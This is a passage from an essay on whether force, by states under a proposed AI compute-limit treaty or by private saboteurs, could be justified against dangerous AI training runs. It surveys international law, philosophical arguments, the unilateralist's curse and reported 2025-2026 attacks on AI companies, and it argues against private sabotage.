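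The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions, one of which is action by the Security Council. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for provisional measures under Article 40, such as a pause while inspectors visit, or order sanctions under Article 41. Under Article 42, it can authorise military force if it considers sanctions inadequate, even if no country has been attacked. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace, and it could say the same of training above a compute limit. Its decisions bind nearly every country, so it could authorise force against non-parties to an AI treaty as well as parties.

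The UN Security Council can authorise force only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, are permanent members and could veto force against themselves. The Council therefore could not authorise force against the countries most likely to build superintelligence, though it could against almost any other.

The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" to it "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether the right begins before the attack does. Some read the words literally and say it does not. Others hold that "inherent" carried over an older customary right, whose best-known statement comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States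 and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

A breach of a compute limit would rarely meet Webster's test, because a long training run leaves plenty of time to deliberate. A UN panel in 2004 accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant one should take its evidence to the Security Council. Some lawyers are more permissive and ask whether the victim has reached its last chance to defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual*, an academic study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took this view. It is closer to Rodin's example of the machine that the victim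 can stop only now, but it still requires an attacker committed to an armed attack. A company that trains a model to sell it isn't planning an attack, and it isn't clear that even a terrible accident with a model would count as an armed attack. Article XII's appeal to Article 51 is therefore weak in law, except where a government is building a model as a weapon and intends to use it.

States also have remedies short of force. A state can respond to another's breach of an obligation owed to it with countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the breach excuses, such as suspending a trade concession. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve the threat or use of force. A state that has not joined the treaty has made no promise about computing power, so training a large model is not in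 itself a breach and does not justify countermeasures. Other states can still take unfriendly but legal steps against it, such as refusing visas or, if no trade agreement forbids it, declining to sell chips.

Cyber sabotage sits on the boundary. An operation that physically wrecks servers probably counts as a use of force. One that only corrupts a training run may not, in which case it could be a lawful countermeasure against a party in breach. For a military strike, the position is roughly this:

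| Enforcer | Possible legal basis | Who can block it beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council | Threat to the peace | Any permanent member |
| Treaty's Executive Council | None of its own, though it can recommend action | The United States or China |
| One party under the treaty | Self-defence, or the target's consent if that is valid | Nobody |
| One state with no agreement | Self-defence | Nobody |

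### When illegal force might still be right

Force can be lawful without being morally permissible, and the reverse is also possible. The Security Council could lawfully authorise the bombing of a harmless weather project, but the technicians who died would still be innocent. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop the persecution of Kosovo's Albanians. The Council had not approved the campaign, and an independent international commission judged it illegal but legitimate.

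In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish legal authority from the right to rule. They think the Security Council has both, despite its secrecy and the lack of any penalty for misusing a veto, because the world is better off with it than without it. They deny that it has *exclusive* legitimacy, which would make it wrong for anyone else to authorise an intervention. The Council has repeatedly failed to stop mass killing, as in Rwanda in 1994, and its permanent members are unlikely to give up the veto. So other states may try to build a better institution for the cases it neglects.

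Buchanan and Keohane's argument gives less support to a lone enforcer than it might seem to. They defend building another institution with its own safeguards, not a general right to act whenever the Security Council refuses. The Council also has no record of failing to stop dangerous AI projects, because nobody has asked it to stop one.

If a state somehow knew that a training run would kill everyone and that only a strike could prevent it, hardly anyone would think a veto should block the strike. But a government can feel certain of this and be wrong. Procedures are most useful in that situation, so a state that bypasses them needs better evidence than one that has first persuaded other countries.

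### What consent adds

A government that joins a treaty with an enforcement clause agrees that other members may disable its illegal chips, so it cannot later complain that they had no business interfering. A country that never joined can still make that complaint. Similarly, under international law, an act that would otherwise wrong a state is lawful if that state validly consents to it, and a treaty creates no duties for states outside it.

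It is less clear that a state can consent to military force years in advance. In a 1995 article, *Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?*, the legal scholar David Wippman argued that a treaty can in principle authorise intervention, since the ban on force protects states from force they don't want. If the government objects when the intervention is due, Wippman thought much depends on whether it can speak for the whole political community. In a divided country, a group that has captured the government may have no right to cancel a guarantee that protects another group.

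Cyprus shows how badly such a guarantee can go. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new republic's constitutional order. If they could not agree on joint action, each could act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring that order. Greek Cypriot leaders denied that this allowed military force. In 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. Its army occupied more than a third of the island and has stayed for half a century. Article XII is worryingly similar because it lets any one party act alone for a stated purpose. It sets more limits, including a ban on permanent occupation and a review afterwards, but until that review the acting party would judge for itself whether it had kept to them.

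The African Union's founding act of 2000 allows it to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if the assembly of member states decides to. Requiring a collective decision makes this power harder to abuse, but it also makes any intervention less likely. In 2016 the assembly declined to send troops to Burundi without the government's consent.

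A later government might withdraw the consent that an earlier one gave. Buchanan and Keohane propose contracts in which a fragile democracy invites chosen states to intervene if somebody violently overthrows its elected government. A legitimate government could revoke the contract at will, but coup leaders could not. The Security Council could also cancel it by nine votes, with no veto. They see the contract as really being with the people, whom the intervention would return to power.

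An AI treaty fits this model poorly. The target would often be a functioning government, perhaps a popular one, and enforcement would protect outsiders at least as much as the target's own people. If a country elected a president who had promised to leave the treaty, Buchanan and Keohane's rule would let the new government end its consent. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the country could still face Protective Actions after withdrawing.

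A compute limit exists to restrain governments that are later tempted to race, and consent that lapses as soon as they are tempted does little to restrain them. The draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, which is a sensible compromise. During that year the departing state must still keep its promises, including its promise to give up its large chip clusters, so its consent covers their seizure. After that, the enforcers can't rely on consent and have to justify force by the danger alone, as they would against a country that never signed.

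Consent also counts for less when a country gives it under pressure or without knowing what it will cover. Treaty law invalidates an agreement that a state signs under an unlawful threat of force, but not usually one that it signs to escape sanctions. Scher and colleagues would allow sanctions as a way to bring in reluctant countries, but the consent of a small country that signs for that reason carries little moral weight. The country also could not know everything it was agreeing to, because the Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus without a vote of the other members. A country might join when the cap was 10²⁴ FLOP and learn two years later that the cap was now 10²³ and that a project at one of its universities had become grounds for force.

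Citizens don't sign the treaty themselves. Their government can reasonably give up its own claim to a warehouse full of chips, but not a technician's right not to be killed. Its consent therefore does most to justify the least violent measures. That consent comes close to settling whether other parties may seize or disable hardware, but does very little to justify killing the people who work beside it. In a dictatorship, it is doubtful whether the government represented its citizens even in giving up the chips.

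### Weak points in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives parties a way to settle disputes before anyone uses force. A party that suspects another can demand an explanation. The suspect must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Executive Council then calls a challenge inspection, the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. The Council can also recommend Protective Actions against a violator. Scher and colleagues hope this process is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling, but their draft does not require them to wait. They point out that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

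Any treaty can be broken, so the possibility that a government might strike without permission is a poor reason to give it permission in advance. If the draft required a vote, a government that struck alone would know it was breaking the rules, and so would everyone else. As written, the draft lets that government claim the whole coalition's authority for a decision it made alone.

The claim to authority is weaker still against non-parties, which have no vote on the cap and no seat on any body that applies it. Scher and colleagues reply that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so nobody can be allowed to stay outside the rules. If they are right about the danger, this is an argument from self-defence or lesser evil, to which the treaty adds at most better evidence. They cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a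 precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions using its authority over all UN members, which the other parties to that treaty lacked.

The treaty's founders, the United States and China, could each block a ruling against themselves. They could also enforce the cap on rivals while overlooking violations by friends. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a particularly difficult case. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the agreement without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Article XII's ban on taking territory might not protect Taiwan, because Beijing already regards it as Chinese territory.

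A strike can still be justified when enforcement is selective, because stopping one catastrophic project saves people even if the government ignores another. But selective enforcement suggests that the government doesn't believe the danger is as great as it says, since a government that feared extinction would also fear it from an ally's data centre. Selective enforcement also undermines any appeal to fairness, because a country has much less reason to accept a limit, or punishment for breaking it, if others can safely ignore the limit.

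### Justification before and review after

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), published a year after the invasion of Iraq, Buchanan and Keohane proposed a way to make preventive force accountable. A state that wanted to attack would first have to make a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an independent review afterwards. The reviewers would check whether its claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate, and an unfavourable finding would bring penalties. The attacker could place money in escrow beforehand so that it could not refuse to pay compensation. The Council could also agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that no permanent member could veto the verdict.

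States that argued against the attack would be accountable too. If the review showed that the attacker had been right, those states might have to help pay for reconstruction or peacekeeping. If the Council blocked a justified attack, the state seeking to attack could take its case to a coalition of democracies with a similar review process.

How would this work for a compute limit? Suppose a government discovers 50,000 H100s at a site that another country has not declared. At full speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours but would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁷. So the scheme would be far too slow to prevent a small breach, though it might be fast enough for a very large one. The accuser would show the Council its evidence of the chips, their electricity use and the refusal to admit inspectors. It would name the buildings it meant to hit, estimate how many people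 would die and pay money into escrow. (It would also be warning the target, which could move the model or post guards.)

After a strike, reviewers could count the chips and perhaps recover enough records to estimate the amount of training. They could not observe what the finished model would have done, because the strike would have stopped its development. In Iraq, by contrast, searchers could look for the weapons and report that they weren't there. Reviewers of an AI strike would therefore be much better at exposing lies about hardware than exaggerations about danger. Even if an enforcer told the truth about every chip, the strike could have killed people unnecessarily. The penalty for wrongly opposing a strike could not be imposed if the result was human extinction.

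The fallback of letting democracies authorise force would also need replacing. Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of it by the time they wrote *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*. One of them had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about a similar proposal, which the Chinese participants found entirely unacceptable. Such an arrangement would be even less suitable for an AI treaty that China had helped to found. It would be more credible to require authorisation from a large majority of all parties, including countries with no frontier AI companies.

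In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee argues that Buchanan and Keohane never show why the target is liable to attack when its aggression is only expected. This is a serious objection, because a fair hearing may make a mistake less likely but cannot make an innocent person liable. Lee also considers whether supreme emergency, Walzer's term for a threat so extreme that it can override the ordinary rules of war, could justify the scheme. He thinks not, partly because Walzer applies the idea to how states fight and not to whether they may start a war, and partly because the threatened harm would have to be much greater. A real threat of extinction would be great enough, so only Lee's first reason applies to AI.

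Other critics, surveyed in Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), doubt that the scheme could control powerful states. Richard Tuck and Nicholas Rengger think that the reviewers would need nearly the power of a world sovereign before their verdict could bind anyone. Peter Sutch objects to giving democracies special rights in a legal order built on the equality of states. Buchanan replies that strong states have a reason to submit because they want allies and credibility, and that weaker states would join to restrain the strong ones. This seems plausible for a medium-sized power, but less so for a government convinced that a rival is months away from superintelligence.

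Banta adds that the scheme pays too little attention to what happens after the war, when a defeated population has no reason to trust the country that attacked it. This objection has less force against a narrow strike, because destroying a data centre needn't involve overthrowing a government. It regains its force if the target rebuilds in secret and the enforcer concludes that the rebuilding will stop only under a new government.

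### The Baruch Plan and the veto

States have argued before about whether anyone should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier and presidential adviser, presented a plan to control nuclear technology to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, a new international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work and license and inspect the rest. Baruch insisted on swift punishment and "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

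The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied by proposing to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, and he refused to give up the veto. Only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time, and it could usually count on a majority in the Security Council. To Moscow, giving up the veto looked like letting Washington impose punishment whenever it wanted. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The veto was probably not the only obstacle, since Stalin already had a nuclear programme and did not want foreigners inspecting it.

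Baruch was right that enforcement means little if the violator can veto it. But Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought the demand for automatic punishment added nothing and would probably ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. *The Preventive Use of Force* helps explain why by quoting the political scientist Inis Claude, who likens the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". When great powers are in sharp conflict, it is safer for the Security Council to stop working than to order a war between them. It would also be safer for the Council to do nothing than to order a strike on an American or Chinese data centre, whatever the voting rules.

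Baruch wanted punishment to be decided collectively, with no violator able to veto the decision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does almost the opposite. It lets one party punish without a collective decision, and a founder can then veto the review. The draft therefore provides neither the reliable enforcement Baruch wanted nor the protection for great powers that Gromyko wanted.

The international authority that Baruch proposed might still be a useful model. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* says that an international monopoly on advanced AI would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of national limits, though it might erode national sovereignty. It also finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, so the alternatives to a monopoly don't have an encouraging record either.

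### Strong global enforcement and the risk of tyranny

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a broader case for powerful global institutions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn beneficial white balls and grey ones with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where physicists discovered how to make a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a source of electricity. Among billions of people, a few would use the method, and no city would be safe.

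Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology could survive only with much stronger preventive policing, much stronger global governance, or both. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can intervene before anyone builds a bomb. He doesn't recommend building this system now, but he argues that if the world is vulnerable, we have a strong reason to want the capacity for that kind of control. That reason has to be weighed against the dangers of having it.

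Superintelligence could destroy its makers by accident, which would make it what Bostrom calls a black ball. If so, his argument supports an authority that no government can veto. It doesn't yet support monitoring everybody, because dangerous training needs thousands of chips, and those are easier to monitor than people. That could change if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year. In a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can do in a week, would then match a run of 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, largely to prevent this. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

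One objection is that an authority able to stop every dangerous project could also stop every opposition movement. Past tyrannies had rivals abroad who sheltered exiles and showed people another way to live. A world tyranny would have no such rivals, as the economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism, so it might last much longer and, like extinction, leave no chance to try again.

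Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could give a handful of people even more power, which is reasonable if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. But this doesn't show why two governments should each be able to enforce a halt alone. Scher and colleagues also mention safeguards, including multilateral control and a narrow scope. Both are reasons to prefer a body that can count chips and inspect buildings, but that has no troops and must persuade countries with different interests before any of them uses force. Such a body would sometimes be too slow, but a would-be tyrant would have much less reason to try to take it over.

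### What lawyers proposed in 2026

As AI companies' warnings grew louder in 2026, several lawyers argued for international rules. In September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, had earlier criticised preventive war on practical grounds. As Banta recounts, Koh argued that a state facing a distant threat can't estimate how much force it needs, so it has an incentive to use as much as possible.

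In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right, audits would support an enforcer's authority as well as compliance with the treaty. An enforcer could point to an independent audit instead of asking the world to trust its own intelligence agencies, and a council could decide sooner if its members already agreed on how many chips there were.

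Others wanted to start with an institution that had no coercive powers. Chesterman and Hall's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (July 2026), as published on NUS's website, proposes an international AI agency that would gather evidence, support common safety standards and give governments somewhere to share information about frontier risks. The agency would not license every model and could start without a universal treaty. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog considers treaty authority indispensable for credible enforcement, but would build it gradually, starting with a framework convention and adding more detailed protocols later.

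This gradual approach has a good chance of attracting members, since countries could agree on inspections before they had to agree on punishment. But until they agreed on punishment, a state that bombed a data centre could claim no more authority than the UN Charter gives it now.

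## Whether private sabotage could be justified

Private sabotage is damage to AI projects by individuals or groups with no state or treaty mandate. If the danger from a training run that would kill everyone justifies an illegal attack by a state, it seems to justify private sabotage too, since the danger is the same no matter who notices it. A lone saboteur might also kill fewer people than an air raid and would be less likely to start a war.

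Anyone who defends a state's strike but rejects private sabotage has to identify something that a state has and a private person lacks. Pointing out that sabotage is a crime isn't enough, since the state's strike might be illegal too.

### What a private person lacks

Philosophers known as reductivists reject the traditional view that waging war requires a special authority. Parry (2017) explains that, for reductivists, the morality of war consists entirely of the principles that govern violence between private individuals, which give authority no special role. A passer-by doesn't need a mandate to stop a murder, and apparently neither does someone who does harm as a lesser evil. In a famous case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. People disagree about whether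 she may divert it, but the disagreement isn't about whether she has the authority.

In *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), the philosopher Cécile Fabre concludes that private individuals can wage a just war. States may fight to protect people's rights, so people whose rights are under grave attack may fight even if they have no state to act for them. They must still meet the other conditions for a just war. *Fabre's Crusade for Justice* objects that the book permits far more wars than traditional theory would, which is a reason to worry about Fabre's view but doesn't refute it.

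*Authority, Self-Determination, and Community in Cosmopolitan War* gives a better reply, that institutions help to specify people's rights and duties, and that a fuller account of this may leave less room for private war. For example, reasonable people disagree about how much computing power is too much, and until some institution sets a limit, a company that trains with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP has not exceeded one that its critics can hold it to. But nobody needs an institution to specify the right not to be killed. Lack of authority therefore counts heavily against a private person who wants to enforce a compute limit, and much less against one who really is preventing a catastrophe.

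A more practical difference is that governments have better access to evidence. They have satellites and intelligence agencies, and a treaty would add inspectors. An outsider can judge only from the building's exterior and the public debate. An engineer on the project is an exception, since she may know more than any government does. She also has options that an outsider lacks, such as refusing to work, persuading colleagues to refuse, or taking her evidence to a regulator.

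The risk of escalation is a reason both for and against private sabotage. A private attack is less likely than an air raid to lead to war, because no government has attacked another. But a government can tell its rival that it will hit one building and then stop, while a saboteur can promise only that he himself will stop, because he can't call off people who copy him. If he gets away, the victim may also blame a foreign power.

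States and private saboteurs differ less in accountability than one might expect. A saboteur who goes into hiding answers to nobody, but one who waits for the police answers to a court and may spend decades in prison. No head of state would face trial or prison under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. States also carry out sabotage in secret, as they did against Iran's centrifuges. A state's clearest advantage is that it can compensate the victims if it turns out to be wrong.

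The existence of lawful alternatives makes a bigger difference. Thomas Aquinas argued that war should be left to rulers partly because a private person can take a grievance to a superior's court. States have no such superior, or only a weak one. A citizen of a democracy can sue, vote, strike, publish and campaign. Fabre can accept all this, because the requirement that force be necessary applies to everybody. The argument is weaker in a dictatorship, and somewhat weaker wherever the authorities punish peaceful protest. Between January and early August 2026, police arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centres, most of whom had acted peacefully (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*). Those arrests are a good reason to defend the right to protest, but the other lawful routes remain open.

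Private sabotage is also much less likely to succeed. When the parties to a treaty destroy an illegal cluster, the treaty stops other countries from taking the violator's place. A saboteur who destroys one company's data centre leaves its competitors free to carry on, and the new leader may be less careful. Even a pause by the whole United States would not delay the field for long, and the loss of one building would delay it far less. A saboteur would therefore endanger people for very little benefit. A state that acts without a treaty has the same problem.

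So Fabre is probably right that a private person's status doesn't rule out force in principle. The remaining differences are the outsider's poor evidence, the lawful alternatives and the low chance of success. All three depend on circumstances, so a hypothetical case can exclude them. If an engineer knew for certain that a run would end in disaster tonight, couldn't reach anybody, and could switch the machines off without hurting anyone, few people would say she should leave them on.

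But someone who is wrong about the danger may feel just as certain as someone who is right. A sincere saboteur might deserve to be excused for being wrong, like the homeowner who mistakes an innocent twin for a murderer, but the technician he injures would still be innocent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes of this kind become more likely as more people are able to make them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, and each acts if she judges that the step would do more good than harm. Because their estimates vary and one person is enough to act, the most favourable estimate determines whether the step is taken, and the group acts more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to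 the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winning bidder is the one who valued the item most highly, which suggests that she has paid too much.

Suppose that sabotaging a certain project would be wrong, that 100 people are able to do it, and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging that it is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 judge correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore:

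*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

Each of these people is right 99% of the time, which is better than most people do on hard moral questions. To reduce the risk of a wrongful attack to 1%, each would have to be wrong only about once in 10,000 times.

Now suppose that five such people must vote, and that sabotage goes ahead only if at least three are in favour. The chance of a wrong decision is the chance that three, four or five of them err together:

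*10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001*

That is about 1 in 100,000. The improvement is enormous, but it depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. People who fear AI often read the same forecasts and the same essays, and officials on a council may rely on the same intelligence. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that one misleading report fools everybody, and that otherwise each person has a 0.5% chance of going wrong independently. Each individual is still wrong about 1% of the time, but the other figures change a great deal:

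| How the errors arise | At least one of 100 acts wrongly | Majority of five decides wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 63% | 0.001% |
| About half from a shared source | 40% | 0.5% |
| All from a shared source | 1% | 1% |

In the middle row, the council is wrong once in 200 cases instead of once in 100,000. If the members share every error, voting gives no protection. A council therefore gains more from members with different sources of information than from additional members who have read the same report.

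The voting rule can also block justified sabotage when the danger is real. If each judge has only a 30% chance of recognising a justified case, a majority of five will approve action about 16% of the time, while 100 people deciding independently will almost certainly include someone who acts. Whether the rule is better overall depends on how often sabotage would be justified and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Because a lone attack is likely to achieve little, wrongful attacks matter more than missed justified ones.

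The same arithmetic applies to governments, since Article XII lets any party act without a vote. If ten states could strike, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be nearly 10%. Private sabotage is worse in this respect mainly because there are far more private individuals than states.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. People can follow it by pooling their evidence before anyone acts, adjusting their own judgement for the curse, or deferring to a group decision or a shared rule. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem, much as a sensible bidder lowers her bid. Someone tempted by sabotage could begin by asking why the many researchers who share the fear of extinction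 have not attacked anything. But people who ask this will mostly hold back, which leaves the decision to people who don't reason this way.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly favour the principle. Plenty of progress has come from people who ignored a consensus. This is a good objection to using the curse against a scientist with an unpopular theory or an employee who leaks a document. It does little to justify sabotage, because other people can't undo a death the way they can rebut a bad theory.

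### The comparison with climate sabotage

Climate activists have argued about sabotage for longer than opponents of AI development have. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the Swedish scholar Andreas Malm argues that decades of peaceful campaigning have failed to stop investment in fossil fuels, and that the movement should therefore be willing to damage the equipment that burns or carries them. He points out that the suffragettes and the opponents of apartheid did not rely on peaceful methods alone. He accepts that damaging property is a kind of violence, but considers it much less serious than violence against people, which he rules out.

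The philosopher Candice Delmas makes a more general case in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public and nonviolent breach of the law by people who accept the legal consequences. Delmas argues that some uncivil disobedience, which may be secret or even violent, can also be justified when it resists serious injustice. She still requires resisters to respect other people's basic interests, including their lives, and to choose the least harmful course that could work.

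Critics reply that a small group has no business imposing its policy on fellow citizens who have considered the question and disagree. They also argue that peaceful movements succeed more often. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against about a quarter of the violent ones. Malm responds that many campaigns classed as nonviolent had a violent wing. It is also unclear how far findings about these campaigns apply to efforts to change energy or AI policy.

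Malm's distinction between property and people is sound, but saboteurs can't always keep to it. In August 1970, opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a University of Wisconsin building that housed an army mathematics centre. They did it in the middle of the night because they expected the building to be empty. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the army's work, and injured three other people. It did little damage to the mathematics centre.

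Damage to a data centre can also harm people far away. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, reported that demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu during protests in 2025, disrupting internet access across the country. That data centre was not an AI facility, but an AI data centre may also run services for hospitals, and a saboteur without inside access has no good way of finding out.

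Open civil disobedience avoids most of these problems. If a hundred people wrongly decide to sit in front of a company's doors, its staff arrive late for work. The unilateralist's curse still makes such mistakes likely, but this hardly matters because they do little harm and everybody can see who made them.

The case for sabotage is stronger for AI than for the climate in one way. A single pipeline adds only a little to global warming, but those who most fear AI think a single training run might cause the whole disaster. The case is weaker in two other ways. Scientists have measured the warming that fossil fuels cause, while the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast. Malm's argument also starts from decades of failed climate diplomacy, and governments have only begun to talk about AI.

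### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Violence against AI companies has so far been rare and has achieved little. WIRED reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the campaign group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence.

The most serious case came in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting a gate on fire, and then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) says he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". He faces federal charges, as well as state charges, including attempted murder, that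 carry 19 years to life.

He pleaded not guilty in May (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). At a hearing in July, the defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

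If the allegations are true, the attack fails almost every test. It endangered a security guard and a family with a small child, and killing Altman would not have stopped OpenAI, which would have replaced him.

Other attacks had less to do with extinction, or had no clear motive. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reported that gunfire struck Altman's home within days of the first attack. Around the same time, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse*. The centre, based at the US military academy at West Point, noted that no court had yet established the allegations in these cases. By September, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported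 threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026), local officials in several parts of the United States were facing threats, and police were arresting residents at public meetings.

That month about ten people smashed the windows of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed slogans on its walls, including one calling for burning data centres. They also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), which relays reports by the Canadian broadcasters CBC and CTV. Mila was an odd target for anyone worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about it. In the Netherlands, police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data centre turned violent (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft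 data center protest turns violent*).

Organisations that campaign for a halt have rejected such attacks. After the April attack, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous. Yudkowsky, who wants states to enforce a treaty by force if necessary, has also rejected violence by individuals.

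A person can consistently expect AI to cause extinction and oppose private sabotage if they believe that sabotage would make the danger worse. Some critics find this position inconsistent because they think anyone who expects extinction should want to stop it by any means.

### Effects on the prospects of a treaty

Defenders of sabotage argue that it could still make a treaty more likely through the radical flank effect, in which militants make moderate campaigners look more reasonable. There is some evidence for this from experiments published in 2022, in which the sociologist Brent Simpson and two colleagues found that support for a moderate faction rose when people also read about a faction using radical tactics. The evidence from real violence is less encouraging. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American civil rights protests in the 1960s found that nonviolent protests increased the Democratic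 vote nearby, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans.

Both findings are about public opinion in the United States, but a treaty would also need China's agreement. An attack on an American data centre would give the US government a reason to fear falling behind, and that fear is already one of the main obstacles to a treaty. The attack would also give companies a good reason to hide where their chips are and who their researchers are, even though a compute limit depends on making both easier to check.

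Attacks also hinder peaceful campaigners. The US attorney in San Francisco promised to treat the April attack as domestic terrorism. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for companies and federal law enforcement to share more information about US citizens. The groups may well have wanted this without any attacks, but each new attack makes the request easier to defend. The Soufan Center (2026) found that, online, threats against individuals have increased and physical sabotage of data centres remains the most common threat.

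Governments could make the opposite mistake and refuse reasonable limits to avoid rewarding violence. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, two researchers interviewed by The National (2026), warned against equating organised opposition to data centres, or calls for regulation, with extremism. Lubrano thinks listening to people's concerns could reduce extremism. Veilleux-Lepage said technology executives had too often treated regulation as a concession to extremists, and that many in the industry were reacting wrongly to a temporary pause on building data centres in New York State.

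Lawful opposition has so far had much more effect than sabotage. Besides the pause in New York, opposition to data centres in the United States was threatening about $130 billion of investment by mid-August, according to Wilkins. Much of this opposition comes from people who object to the noise or the electricity bills, and companies can respond by building elsewhere, so it is no substitute for a treaty. But it has delayed more computing power than any saboteur has, without giving either government a new reason to refuse to negotiate.

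## Proportionality when the catastrophe is uncertain

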